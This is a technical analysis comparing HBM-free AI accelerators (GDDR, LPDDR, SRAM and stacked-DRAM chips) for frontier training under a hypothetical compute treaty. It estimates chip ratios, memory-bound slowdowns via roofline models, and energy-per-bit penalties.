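Whether HiBL is LPDDR or a stack makes no difference to the chip ratio, because the processor receives the same number of bytes per second either way. It could matter a lot for a treaty. If HiBL is LPDDR, Huawei is already shipping large processors with phone-type memory, and Epoch AI expects them to make up about half of its AI chips in 2026. If HiBL is a stack, inspectors who monitor stacking equipment might detect it, but a rule based on speed might not cover it. A module with 200 gigabytes per second would fall below the American threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre if it covered more than 100 square millimetres.

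Two American companies have also announced accelerators with LPDDR. Intel's Crescent Island has 160 gigabytes of it, and each card of Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 gigabytes, more than five times as much as an H200. That much memory suits inference with large models, and both companies present their chips as inference products. Their launch announcements in October 2025 gave no BF16 speeds, so there is no basis for calculating a chip ratio.

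### Processors with SRAM

Little SRAM fits on a die. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which would fill the SRAM on a couple of thousand ordinary dies. Training also needs several times that much memory for other data.

Cerebras, an American company, gets around this by making an entire silicon wafer into one processor. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which is a lot for SRAM but less than a third of the H200's memory. Cerebras designed the machine for both training and inference. For large models, the system stores the weights in separate cabinets of conventional memory and streams them to the wafer one layer at a time, so the wafer can process many tokens with each layer before the next one arrives.

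The Cerebras system is the clearest proof that a purpose-built training machine can work without HBM, but it is less useful for estimating what a treaty-breaker would pay. TSMC makes the wafers and only Cerebras sells the systems, so a state couldn't easily buy a large number without anyone noticing, and copying the design would take a lot of engineering. The advertised speed of 125 quadrillion operations per second also seems to include multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so comparing it with the dense figures in the table would repeat the sparse-mode error.

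Tesla's Dojo, which Tesla designed to train the software for its cars, is an imperfect example of a training machine without HBM. Each processor had about 440 megabytes of SRAM and no DRAM of its own, but the interface cards that fed data to the processors from the machine's edges contained HBM. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is an inference chip. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes it as dominated by SRAM and free of HBM, and traces it to Nvidia's $20 billion acquisition of Groq's inference technology. Nvidia offers it as part of the Vera Rubin platform, whose GPUs have HBM. The LPU helps with decode, where bandwidth matters most, so in principle it could help generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. But a buyer who used it as Nvidia intends would still need HBM for the rest of the system.

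### DRAM bonded to the processor

Stacked conventional DRAM could eliminate the bandwidth penalty. Doubling the width of a square die quadruples its area and arithmetic capacity but only doubles the length of its edge, where HBM has to connect. Epoch AI describes how memory bonded above or below the die avoids this limit, because its connections grow at the same rate as arithmetic capacity.

Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up, says it has built a large AI chip, the DF1000, this way. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) reports the company's claims of 520 trillion BF16 operations per second, a little over half the H200's speed, and 6.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, a third more than the H200's. The chip uses a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind Nvidia's, and the company says its whole supply chain is in China.

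*China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the company uses hybrid bonding, which it says allows ten times as many vertical connections and five times the bandwidth for the same amount of memory. The company also promises software for distributed training, so the DF1000, unlike most HBM-free designs, is meant to train large models.

The bandwidth claim is plausible, because stacking allows a wide vertical connection. The arithmetic claim is harder to believe. Nvidia's V100, a very large chip from 2017 on a process slightly better than 14 nanometres, did 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the DF1000 would have to do four times as much. Huawei uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, on a much newer process, to get a speed similar to the one claimed for the DF1000.

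Newer designs waste less silicon than the V100, and Dongfang Suanxin may be putting several dies in one package. But using more silicon on an old process usually means much higher power draw, and TrendForce reports neither the chip's power draw nor its memory capacity. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the energy ratio or the number of chips a given model would need.

It is also unclear whether any DF1000s exist outside Dongfang Suanxin. In July 2026 the company called the chip ready for mass production and expected to ship it by the end of the year. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) puts the start of mass production in late 2026. No delivery or independent test seems to have been made public by late November. The company's whole schedule looks optimistic, because it also planned to launch a successor, twice as fast, in that same quarter.

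Its founder, Wei Shaojun, said, according to TrendForce, that stacking several layers often lowers yields and that the lack of advanced manufacturing remains the ultimate limit on performance.

Yields can fall quickly as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, but only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies with the same defect density do. If each stack needs two good dies and the manufacturer doesn't test them before bonding, about half of the small stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones. The DF1000 should do better, because 14-nanometre processes are mature and DRAM makers build in spare cells to replace faulty ones. Even so, success with a small stacked chip is weak evidence that a large one would succeed.

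So far, the small chips are further along in development than those for data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*, reports that another Shanghai company claims its TC1000 series is in production, but these chips are for edge devices, which run AI outside data centres. d-Matrix and Alchip are developing a data-centre accelerator with stacked DRAM, and eeNews Europe's *3D DRAM breakthrough promises major AI inference performance gains* describes it as a product for inference.

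Export controls would do little to stop a Chinese company from trying this route. According to Epoch AI, the American controls don't cover most wafer-bonding tools, though they do cover the tools that fill the vertical connections with metal. A treaty that tracked only HBM stacks could miss this route too.

### Which chips to cost

A chip designed for inference may still be able to train a model. The backward pass is mostly more matrix multiplication, so hardware that can run the forward pass can usually run the backward pass too, if somebody writes the software. But the chip may lack fast 16-bit arithmetic, enough memory for the extra data that training has to keep, or links that let thousands of chips share their results.

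The 950PR does not obviously lack any of these. It has the same processor die as Huawei's training chip, and Xu gives the same link speed for both. But that speed may apply only to the version in Huawei's large servers, and a separate Atlas 350 card could have slower links.

Whether a state could get enough chips depends partly on who makes the memory. The Standard's *China's CXMT says new memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026) reports that CXMT is mass-producing new LPDDR5X chips with 50 percent more capacity than its previous ones. But Downing finds no GDDR among the company's products. A Chinese programme limited to domestic memory would therefore probably use LPDDR, and one that used GDDR would depend on foreign suppliers or smuggled graphics cards.

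The RTX PRO 6000 is the best main case for GDDR because its processor is made on nearly the same TSMC process as the H200's, it lacks the RTX 5090's artificial speed limit, and it is on sale. The RTX 5090 is also worth costing because it is the card a state could most easily collect in small batches, and a published training run used it.

The Atlas 350 is the best choice for a Chinese domestic route, and the 950DT can serve as a check on how much of the penalty comes from memory. Huawei seems to treat slow memory as a stopgap. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, should have 9.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, six times as much as the 950PR, and Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it will go back to slower memory. A state that could not get HBM might have to keep making the 950PR or redesign the chips meant to succeed it.

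The DF1000 belongs in the estimate only as an optimistic scenario. If the claims about it hold up, it would need slightly fewer chips than any other candidate and would have no bandwidth disadvantage. But any total for it would rest on a press announcement, and its energy use would be a guess. The other designs can be left out. Crescent Island, the AI200, the Groq 3 LPU and the d-Matrix accelerator are inference products, and there aren't enough figures to cost them. The TC1000 is for edge devices, Dojo used HBM and no longer has a team, and Cerebras machines would be very hard to buy unnoticed.

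If every chip reached the same utilisation as the reference, replacing one H200 would take 2.0 RTX PRO 6000s, 2.5 Atlas 350s, 4.7 RTX 5090s or 1.9 DF1000s. These ratios are based only on peak arithmetic throughput and don't yet include time spent waiting for memory.

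## How far slower memory holds back the arithmetic

The time a chip spends waiting for memory depends on both the chip and the job. Engineers estimate it with the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph. The model describes a job by its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP the chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Then

attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

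A job is memory-bound at low arithmetic intensity, where its speed rises in proportion to bandwidth. It becomes compute-bound when it reaches the chip's peak speed, after which more bandwidth doesn't make it faster. The change happens at the ridge point, the intensity equal to the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Ridge point in BF16 (FLOP per byte) | Ridge point in FP8 |
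|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (HBM) | 206 | 412 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 116 | 233 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 280 | 560 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced | ~312 | 625 |
| Huawei Atlas 350 | ~279 | ~557 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (HBM) | ~125 | 250 |

A chip with a low ridge point is easier to keep busy. An H200 with the RTX PRO 6000's memory would have a ridge point of 550 in BF16. The model somewhat overstates performance, because it assumes that memory delivers its full rated bandwidth and that the chip can calculate and move data at the same time.

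### Why large matrix products tolerate slow memory

Suppose 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, pass through a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. This takes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 FLOP, or about 550 billion. In BF16, which uses 2 bytes per number, the chip has to read 67 megabytes of token data and 134 megabytes of weights, then write 67 megabytes of results. Dividing the FLOP by the total of 268 megabytes gives an intensity of about 2,048 FLOP per byte, ten times the H200's ridge point and seven times the RTX PRO 6000's. On the RTX PRO 6000, the arithmetic would take 1.09 milliseconds and the transfers only 0.15 milliseconds.

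Real traffic is heavier because this ideal figure assumes that every number is transferred only once. In practice, the software divides the results into tiles and fetches the matching strips of both matrices for each tile. A tile of 128 × 256 results allows only about 85 FLOP per byte fetched. If every tile had to fetch its own strips from main memory, even an H200 would run at 41 percent of its peak.

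The chip avoids most of this with a cache, a pool of SRAM on the processor die. Many tiles run at once, and neighbouring tiles need the same strips, so one fetch into the cache can serve all of them. If 128 tiles run together as a block of 2,048 × 2,048 results and share perfectly, the intensity of the whole product is about 910, less than half the ideal but still more than three times the RTX PRO 6000's ridge point. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same logic to predict running times, with the slowest of the arithmetic units, the cache and the HBM setting the pace at each step.

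Slow memory can still slow the arithmetic if the software shares data badly. *Hand-Written PTX Tensor-Core GEMM Kernels* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's L4, an inference card with GDDR, in which memory limited the speed of large 16-bit matrix products. With 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, the active tiles fit in the cache and memory was no longer the bottleneck. The tests used hand-written code, and Nvidia's own libraries may do better.

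Results from Huawei's chips are another reason for caution. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on the Ascend 910C. During ordinary matrix products, the units that load data were busy 96 percent of the time, while the multipliers were busy only about half the time. The 910C's HBM has twice the bandwidth of the 950PR's memory, so a 950PR might do worse. However, the 910C's cache may have caused some of the delay.

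Large matrix products should lose little speed on GDDR or LPDDR if the software is good. This matters a lot for the estimate because these products make up nearly all the FLOP in pretraining, the phase before reinforcement learning.

### The work that does wait

Matrix products account for a smaller share of the time than of the FLOP. Between matrix products, the model normalises its data by reading each number, rescaling it with a few operations, and writing it back. This takes roughly one FLOP per byte, so every chip in the table is memory-bound, and an RTX PRO 6000 would take 2.7 times as long as an H200 on the same data. The same is true of activation functions, additions and conversions between number formats.

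Programmers can reduce this traffic by fusing several steps into one, so that intermediate results stay on the processor die. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes combining an activation function with the conversion to FP8 that follows it, which halves the data moved. A well-known example is FlashAttention, a fused version of the step that relates each token to earlier ones. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that FlashAttention cut the time for that step by 35 percent in the forward pass and 25 percent in the backward pass.

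Slower memory also holds back larger models less. Doubling the width of a model's layers quadruples the arithmetic in the matrix products but only doubles the number-by-number work. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) confirms that matrix products take up most of the running time in wide layers. Measurements on small models may therefore overstate how long a frontier run would wait for memory.

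The optimiser, which adjusts the weights at the end of each step, is also memory-bound. Adam, the usual choice, moves roughly 30 bytes per weight to do about a dozen operations. But it runs only once per batch, and training on a batch of a million tokens takes 6 million FLOP per weight, or 200,000 FLOP for each byte the optimiser moves. Its share of the time should therefore be tiny if the chips divide the update among themselves. The share can be much larger in tests with small batches. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two short texts per GPU in each batch, the optimiser took 37 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent with 32 texts.

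Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run on slow memory because each expert gets only a small batch. If each token goes to 4 of 128 experts, a batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert an average of 256. For an expert matrix of 4,096 × 1,536 weights, arithmetic intensity is at best about 208 FLOP per byte. That is just enough to keep an H200 busy, but an RTX PRO 6000 could reach only 74 percent of its peak. *SonicMoE* (2025) shows that intensity falls as experts get smaller and as each token uses a smaller share of them, and designers have been moving in both directions.

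Experiments have given different results on how much small experts slow down computation. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) divided 65,536 tokens among increasing numbers of experts and found that the time rose sharply, although the FLOP stayed the same. *DOT-MoE* (2026) found no slowdown in inference with up to 148 experts, because the software handled all of them in a few large operations. But the active share of the network stayed at a quarter in that test, so each expert still received about a quarter of the tokens. The first result is a better guide to models that use only a few percent of their experts at a time.

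Engineers can give each expert a larger batch by collecting tokens from many chips. This reduces the load on memory but increases it on the links between chips, which are another weakness of graphics cards.

FP8 also makes waiting for memory more likely. It doubles the ridge point, while the matrix product in the example above gets only 1.6 times as many FLOP per byte if its results stay in BF16. The product still stays well above the ridge point, but the rest of the step doesn't speed up. If memory-bound work took 20 percent of the time in BF16 and FP8 halved the remaining 80 percent, the memory-bound share would rise to 33 percent. Converting numbers to FP8 also takes time, nearly 20 percent as long as the matrix product on one Nvidia chip, according to *Every Attention Matters*. Luo and colleagues handled this on their RTX 5090s by testing increasingly large batches until the speed stopped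 rising, which is similar to finding the ridge point by experiment.

### How much of a pretraining step waits

Three profiling studies give a rough idea of how much training time is memory-bound. In Zhang and colleagues' study, on Nvidia's A800, normalisation and similar work took about a fifth of the time spent on the forward and backward passes. With the optimiser included, the memory-bound share was about a quarter of the whole step at the larger batch size.

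In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on eight of AMD's MI300X accelerators. Matrix products took about 60 percent of the forward and backward time, and the optimiser added little to the total. A good part of the other 40 percent went to FlashAttention, which also contains matrix products, so the memory-bound share was probably well below 40 percent. They used no advanced fusion beyond FlashAttention, so a tuned system would spend less time waiting for memory.

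The *SLAI T-Rex* profile of DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks much worse. Excluding communication, matrix products took only a third of the computing time, while units that mostly moved data took 37 percent. The model's unusual form of attention also spent much of its time gathering scattered data. But the profile was taken before the system's engineers fused these steps. Their full set of improvements, including better communication, raised utilisation from 12 to 34 percent.

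None of these is a well-tuned frontier run. About 20 percent seems a fair guess for pretraining a large dense model, and models with many small experts or complicated attention could be well above that.

### Rollouts depend on bandwidth

Reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth because the chip has to read all the active weights for each new token of a rollout. In BF16, each weight takes 2 bytes and is used for 2 FLOP per text in the batch, so the arithmetic intensity of generating rollouts, in FLOP per byte of weights read, equals the number of texts generated at once. If weights were the only memory traffic, about 280 texts would keep an RTX PRO 6000 busy. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token would need 32 times as many, or about 9,000. *Sieve* (2026) found that, in two recent models of this type, more than half the experts were still memory-bound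 at a batch size of 256.

The stored data on each text, called the key-value cache, adds traffic that the texts generally can't share. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, this comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. The roofline model then gives these figures:

| Texts written at once | Data moved per new token | FLOP per byte | H200 arithmetic in use | RTX PRO 6000 arithmetic in use |
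|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.4 GB | 14 | 7% | 5% |
| 64 | 4.8 GB | 33 | 16% | 12% |
| 256 | 3.2 GB | 51 | 25% | 18% |
| 1,024 | 2.8 GB | 58 | 28% | 21% |

Larger batches help a lot at first, but the gains almost stop once the key-value caches dominate the memory traffic. With texts this long, no batch size makes either chip compute-bound, so the penalty for each rollout stays equal to the ratio of the bandwidths, even though larger batches reduce the time per rollout on both chips. With texts of 1,000 tokens each, a large enough batch could raise the arithmetic intensity above every BF16 ridge point in the first table.

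CSIS's illustration of GPUs that spend 90 percent of their time waiting fits the first row well, where the H200 waits 93 percent of the time even with HBM.

Real text generation may depend less on bandwidth than it does in the model. *Accelerating large language model inference with HBM3E*, by Vieira Zacarias, Grevelink and colleagues, reports a test by Micron, which makes HBM. The test compared the H100 with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed but 43 percent more bandwidth. When each GPU wrote one text at a time, the H200 was only 1.2 times as fast. That speedup would be expected if bandwidth limited the H100 for about 55 percent of its running time, although the test used 4-bit weights, which add extra work. The advantage grew to 1.8 times when the H200 used its larger memory to write 120 texts at once instead of 48. So memory capacity may matter as much as bandwidth, and a chip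 with slow memory needs a lot of capacity.

Batches also shrink as texts finish. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured one batch in which 99 percent of the texts finished within 30 seconds but the last took about 123 seconds. For most of that time the chips were writing only a few texts, at very low intensity. Starting with a larger batch doesn't fix this. One remedy is speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights less often. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) points out that this speeds up only the writing, not the scoring and learning that follow.

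Generating rollouts usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites measurements of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of each step when training waits for all rollouts to finish. *EfficientRollout* measured an average of 64 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) reports 65 percent across four training methods with a smaller model.

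These are shares of a reinforcement learning step, not of a whole frontier run. There are few good public figures on how frontier developers divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and this is one of the weakest points in the estimate.

### Blending the two kinds of work

If *m* is the share of the reference run's time that bandwidth limits, and *b* is the factor by which bandwidth falls while total arithmetic stays the same, then

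slowdown = (1 − *m*) + *m* × *b*

Huawei's 950DT and 950PR are the simplest case, because only their memory differs and *b* is 2.5. If memory bandwidth limits the run for 40 percent of its time on the 950DT, the run takes 0.6 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6 times as long on the 950PR.

A memory-bound share of 40 percent would require a lot of reinforcement learning. For example, reinforcement learning might take 36 percent of the reference run's time, with rollouts taking 70 percent of that, or 25 percent of the total. If a fifth of the remaining time were also memory-bound, that would add the other 15 percent. Without reinforcement learning, the share would be nearer 20 percent and the slowdown nearer 1.3.

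Larger generation batches can either reduce or increase the slowdown. If they made rollouts twice as fast on both chips, the bandwidth-limited share in this example would fall from 40 to 31 percent and the slowdown from 1.6 to 1.47. But if only the 950DT had enough memory for the larger batches, only its run would get shorter, and the slowdown would rise to 1.83.

For the Nvidia cards, *b* is 1.36, the ratio of the two ridge points. Comparing single chips would give 2.7, but it takes about two RTX PRO 6000s to match one H200's arithmetic, and together they have 3.5 terabytes per second of bandwidth against the H200's 4.8.

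| Comparison at equal total arithmetic | *b* | Slowdown if *m* is 20% | Slowdown if *m* is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR instead of 950DT | 2.5 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Imaginary H200 with the RTX PRO 6000's memory | 2.7 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| RTX PRO 6000s instead of H200s | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Atlas 350s instead of H200s | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

The first two rows estimate what HBM is worth to a chip designer, so they are the ones to use for judging the effect of HBM controls. The last two show how much to add to the chip ratios based on peak speed. If bandwidth is the limit 40 percent of the time, matching the speed of one H200 would take 2.2 RTX PRO 6000s instead of 2.0, or 2.9 Atlas 350s instead of 2.5. The adjustment is small because the extra chips needed for arithmetic also add memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 needs no adjustment, because the 4.7 cards that match an H200's peak speed have more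 combined bandwidth than it does.

The formula treats all work as either fully memory-bound or unaffected. It misses operations such as the small experts above, which keep an H200 busy but not an RTX PRO 6000, so it may somewhat underestimate the slowdown for mixture-of-experts models. But even if bandwidth limited every moment of the run, the slowdown from bandwidth alone could not exceed *b*, so the imaginary H200 with GDDR would take at most 2.7 times as long.

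## Energy per bit and the memory's share of accelerator power

Training without HBM can take more electricity as well as more time, because the alternatives may use more energy to deliver the same data. Engineers compare memories by energy per bit, the energy needed to move one bit between memory and processor, measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip in training may move around 10 trillion bits a second, so each extra picojoule per bit adds roughly 10 watts.

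### Where the energy goes

Sending a bit means changing the voltage on a wire. The energy this takes grows with the length of the wire and with the square of the voltage. HBM's wires to the processor are a few millimetres long, while the wires to a GDDR chip cross several centimetres of circuit board.

GDDR's faster lines also raise its energy per bit. Each GDDR line on an RTX 5090 runs over four times as fast as an HBM3E line. At that rate the signal weakens and blurs as it crosses the board, so both ends need stronger drivers and extra circuits to recover it. HBM avoids most of this by using more lines, each running more slowly.

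The memory also uses energy internally. Before reading data, it has to activate a row, which copies thousands of cells into a buffer. If the software reads data in order, one activation serves many reads and uses little energy per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, models HBM with 0.18 pJ per bit for activation and 0.25 pJ for the interface to the processor. Wires inside the memory chips add 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and the vertical connections add 0.148 pJ per layer. A published total for HBM3E is 3.44 pJ per bit, so activation and the interface would make up an eighth of it, and most of the rest would come from moving data inside the stack.

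Tests on real chips also show that internal wires affect power consumption. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured 36 HBM2 chips. Reading from the regions that probably have the longest internal wires drew 8 percent more current. Data that kept the internal wires switching drew 29 percent more current than data that did not.

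DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory also has to refresh them many times a second. Olgun and colleagues found that constant reading drew about four times as much current as constant refreshing, and in normal use the memory refreshes only at intervals. Refresh therefore adds little to the power use of a busy memory, but it matters more in a large one that sits mostly idle. Patel and colleagues, however, identify refresh as a major use of power in HBM.

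### Published figures

Published figures for one kind of memory can differ by a factor of two, partly because some cover only the DRAM and others add the path across the processor. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for predicting the energy use of AI systems, gives 4.6 pJ per bit for the HBM on Nvidia's A100, plus 8.5 pJ for the path across the processor. It uses the same 8.5 pJ for every type of memory, so the path doesn't affect the difference between any two types. Energy use also depends on the data. In the tests by Olgun and colleagues, the average current ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 amperes depending only on the pattern of ones and zeros.

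The best figures for HBM come from sensors on working GPUs. In a read test by Olgun and colleagues on three H200s, the memory drew an average of 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the memory in a version of the H100 with HBM2E drew about 125 watts when bandwidth was the limit. This would be 6.5 pJ per bit at the full rated bandwidth, but the chip didn't reach that rate, so the real figure must be somewhat higher.

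Micron's *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads* gives LPDDR5X's power as 19.9 watts at 293 gigabytes per second, or 8.5 pJ per bit. Micron sells this memory, and the power figure comes from an Nvidia model rather than a sensor.

| Memory | pJ per bit | Type of figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on an A100 | 4.6 | Derived from measurements | DRAM, without the path across the processor | Karfakis and colleagues |
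| HBM2E on an H100 | At least 6.5 | Measured | Memory stacks and their interface | Ujeniya and colleagues |
| HBM3E on an H200 | 6.9 | Measured | Memory stacks and their interface | Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM3E | 3.44 | Published specification | Unclear | *RPU* |
| HBM4 | 6.2 to 6.7 | Simulated | Memory stacks and their interface | Olgun and colleagues |
| GDDR7 | 10.0 | Estimated from circuit papers | DRAM, without the path across the processor | Karfakis and colleagues |
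| LPDDR5X | 5.0 | Vendor's figure | DRAM, without the path across the processor | Karfakis and colleagues |
| LPDDR5X | 8.5 | Vendor's power model | DRAM | Micron |
| Stacked conventional DRAM | 0.88 | Designers' figure | Interface only | Bai and colleagues (2020), cited by Karfakis and colleagues |
| SRAM beside the arithmetic units | 1.6 | Measured | Cells and local wires | Karfakis and colleagues |
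| SRAM in the shared cache | 4.7 | Measured | Cells and wires across the die | Karfakis and colleagues |

The DRAM figures should not include the memory controller, which is on the processor. HBM3 and GDDR6 are left out because none of the chips to be costed uses them.

Reading from the shared SRAM cache takes three times as much energy as reading from SRAM beside the arithmetic units. The cells are similar, but the data travels farther. A system that relied on SRAM alone would also have to fetch a lot of data from other chips, and Karfakis and colleagues put the energy used by the link between two GPUs at 8 pJ per bit.

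The GDDR7 figure matters most for the estimate, but it is one of the weakest figures. Karfakis and colleagues derived it from a 2017 study of DRAM design and a 2024 circuit paper, without measuring a graphics card. Their GDDR7 figure exceeds their own figure for HBM by 5.4 pJ per bit, the measured figure for HBM3E by 3.1 pJ, and the published specification by 6.6 pJ. A penalty of 4 pJ per bit is a reasonable working value, but it could be as high as 7 pJ.

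HBM's energy use also varies between suppliers. Vieira Zacarias and colleagues, who work for Micron, report that a competitor's HBM3E used 20 percent more power than Micron's at half the available bandwidth and up to 30 percent more at full bandwidth. If they are right, the choice of HBM supplier could change energy use by up to 2 pJ per bit, half the assumed gap between HBM and GDDR.

### Why LPDDR is efficient but slow

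LPDDR5X comes close to HBM in energy per bit. The gap is 0.4 pJ in the figures from Karfakis and colleagues and 1.6 pJ if Micron's figure is compared with the H200 measurement. *Understanding the Interactions of Workloads and DRAM Types* (2019) explains that low-power DRAM saves energy by running at a lower voltage and shutting down parts that aren't in use. The tradeoff is that each request takes longer and each chip holds less. An accelerator can tolerate the longer delay because it keeps many requests going at once.

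But lowering the voltage doesn't make room for more wires along the edge of a processor. The processor in Micron's test had only 512 data lines to its LPDDR5X, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, the same speed as HBM3E. Matching the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second would take 6,000 of these lines, far more than a circuit board has room for.

In the conference talk *HBM*, memory consultant Greenberg (2025) puts HBM4's bandwidth at about 1.5 terabits per second per millimetre of processor edge. He rates HBM highest on this measure and says neither LPDDR nor GDDR7 can match its bandwidth.

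Designers can get around the edge limit by placing LPDDR farther from the processor and connecting it through fast serial links. But in the design that Karfakis and colleagues studied, the links and a switch added 10.5 pJ per bit. This brought the total for LPDDR5X, including the path across the processor, to 24.0 pJ per bit, compared with 18.5 for GDDR7 on the board and 13.1 for HBM. A chip designed for lower bandwidth can keep LPDDR's energy advantage. If the memory on Huawei's Atlas 350 is LPDDR, the penalty is therefore mostly lower speed, with very little extra energy per bit.

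### Calculating memory power in training

The power that goes into moving data is

memory power = bytes per second × 8 × energy per bit

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. The number of bytes per second depends on how fast the chip is working and on the arithmetic intensity, the FLOP it does per byte moved:

bytes per second = useful FLOP/s / arithmetic intensity

An H200 at 40 percent utilisation does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. If it does 400 FLOP per byte of memory traffic, it moves 1 terabyte per second. Each extra picojoule per bit then adds 8 watts, so GDDR's penalty of 4 picojoules per bit adds 32 watts, which is under 5 percent of the chip's 700 watts.

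At 100 FLOP per byte, the same arithmetic needs 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Each picojoule per bit adds 32 watts, and the GDDR penalty grows to 128 watts, or 18 percent of the chip's power, which would noticeably affect the electricity bill.

No GDDR card in this comparison can move 4 terabytes per second, so a real one would do the work more slowly. The extra energy for moving the data would be the same, though, because the number of bytes doesn't change:

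extra energy = total FLOP × 8 × extra energy per bit / arithmetic intensity

For the frontier target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the penalty of 4 pJ per bit comes to 11 GWh at 400 FLOP per byte and 44 GWh at 100 FLOP per byte. The reference system's boards use 246 GWh.

The right intensity depends on the mix of work. Well-cached matrix products do about 900 FLOP per byte, so at this speed they would move about 0.4 terabytes per second. If the chip also spends 20 percent of its time limited by memory, at the H200's full 4.8 terabytes per second, the average rises by almost 1 terabyte per second to 1.4, or about 290 FLOP per byte. The GDDR penalty is then 45 watts, or 6 percent. With 40 percent of the time limited by memory, as in a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, the average is 2.4 terabytes per second and the penalty is 75 watts, or 11 percent.

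The formula can underestimate the memory's total power. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses the same product of bits and energy per bit, but multiplies it by a factor of 1 or more to account for inefficiency. Memory also draws power when it isn't moving data. The HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested drew about a tenth as much current at idle as when reading. If the H200's memory behaves the same way, it would draw about 95 watts in the first of the two cases and 140 watts in the second, or 14 and 20 percent of the chip's rated power.

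### What measurements show

Direct measurements of memory's share of accelerator power during language-model training seem scarce. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) logged power ten times a second while several kinds of Nvidia GPU fine-tuned models, but it recorded only each GPU's total power.

The closest figures come from Ujeniya and colleagues, who had H100s multiply large matrices of 64-bit numbers. The memory drew 100 to 110 watts, or about 15 percent of the GPU's 700-watt limit. The formula gives 14 percent, but the agreement may be partly luck. At 6.5 pJ per bit, 100 watts corresponds to about 1.9 terabytes per second, nearly 80 percent of what this memory can deliver, and a well-cached matrix product shouldn't need that much. Heavy traffic is a likely explanation, because they chose a matrix size just below the point where memory became a severe bottleneck. If traffic was lighter, much of the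 power may not depend on it. Either way, the memory might draw less than 15 percent of the limit during matrix products with good caching.

AMD can measure the power used by separate parts of its MI300X accelerator. In *CompPow*, Aga and Ibrahim (2026) tested matrix products of the sizes found in Llama models. The compute dies used the most power, and the dies containing the cache and memory interface used more power as arithmetic intensity fell. This fits the formula's prediction, but the paper gives only relative values, so its results can't confirm a percentage.

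Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim (2024) found in *FinGraV* that energy estimates for short operations can be wrong by up to 80 percent, because an operation may finish in less than a millisecond while the power sensor averages over a longer period. Tests that run steadily for many minutes, like those by Ujeniya and colleagues, largely avoid this problem.

Even when memory limits an accelerator's speed, other components use most of the power. *AMMA* (2026) examined an H100 processing a single long text, which used only 5 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity but still drew 693 watts. In the study's model, the HBM used less than 200 watts of this, while the cache, on-chip network and control circuits used about 370.

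A chip doesn't save much energy while it waits for memory. In the streaming test by Ujeniya and colleagues, the H100 drew about 350 watts and the H200 about 550, so a waiting chip may draw anything from half its rated power to nearly all of it. A longer run can therefore add more to energy use than less efficient transfers do. If memory limited 20 percent of the reference run, an H200 with the RTX PRO 6000's memory would take 1.33 times as long. The extra time would add roughly 17 to 33 percent to its energy use, compared with 6 percent for the less efficient transfers. For a cluster of real RTX PRO 6000s, which would take only 7 percent longer, the two effects are about the same size.

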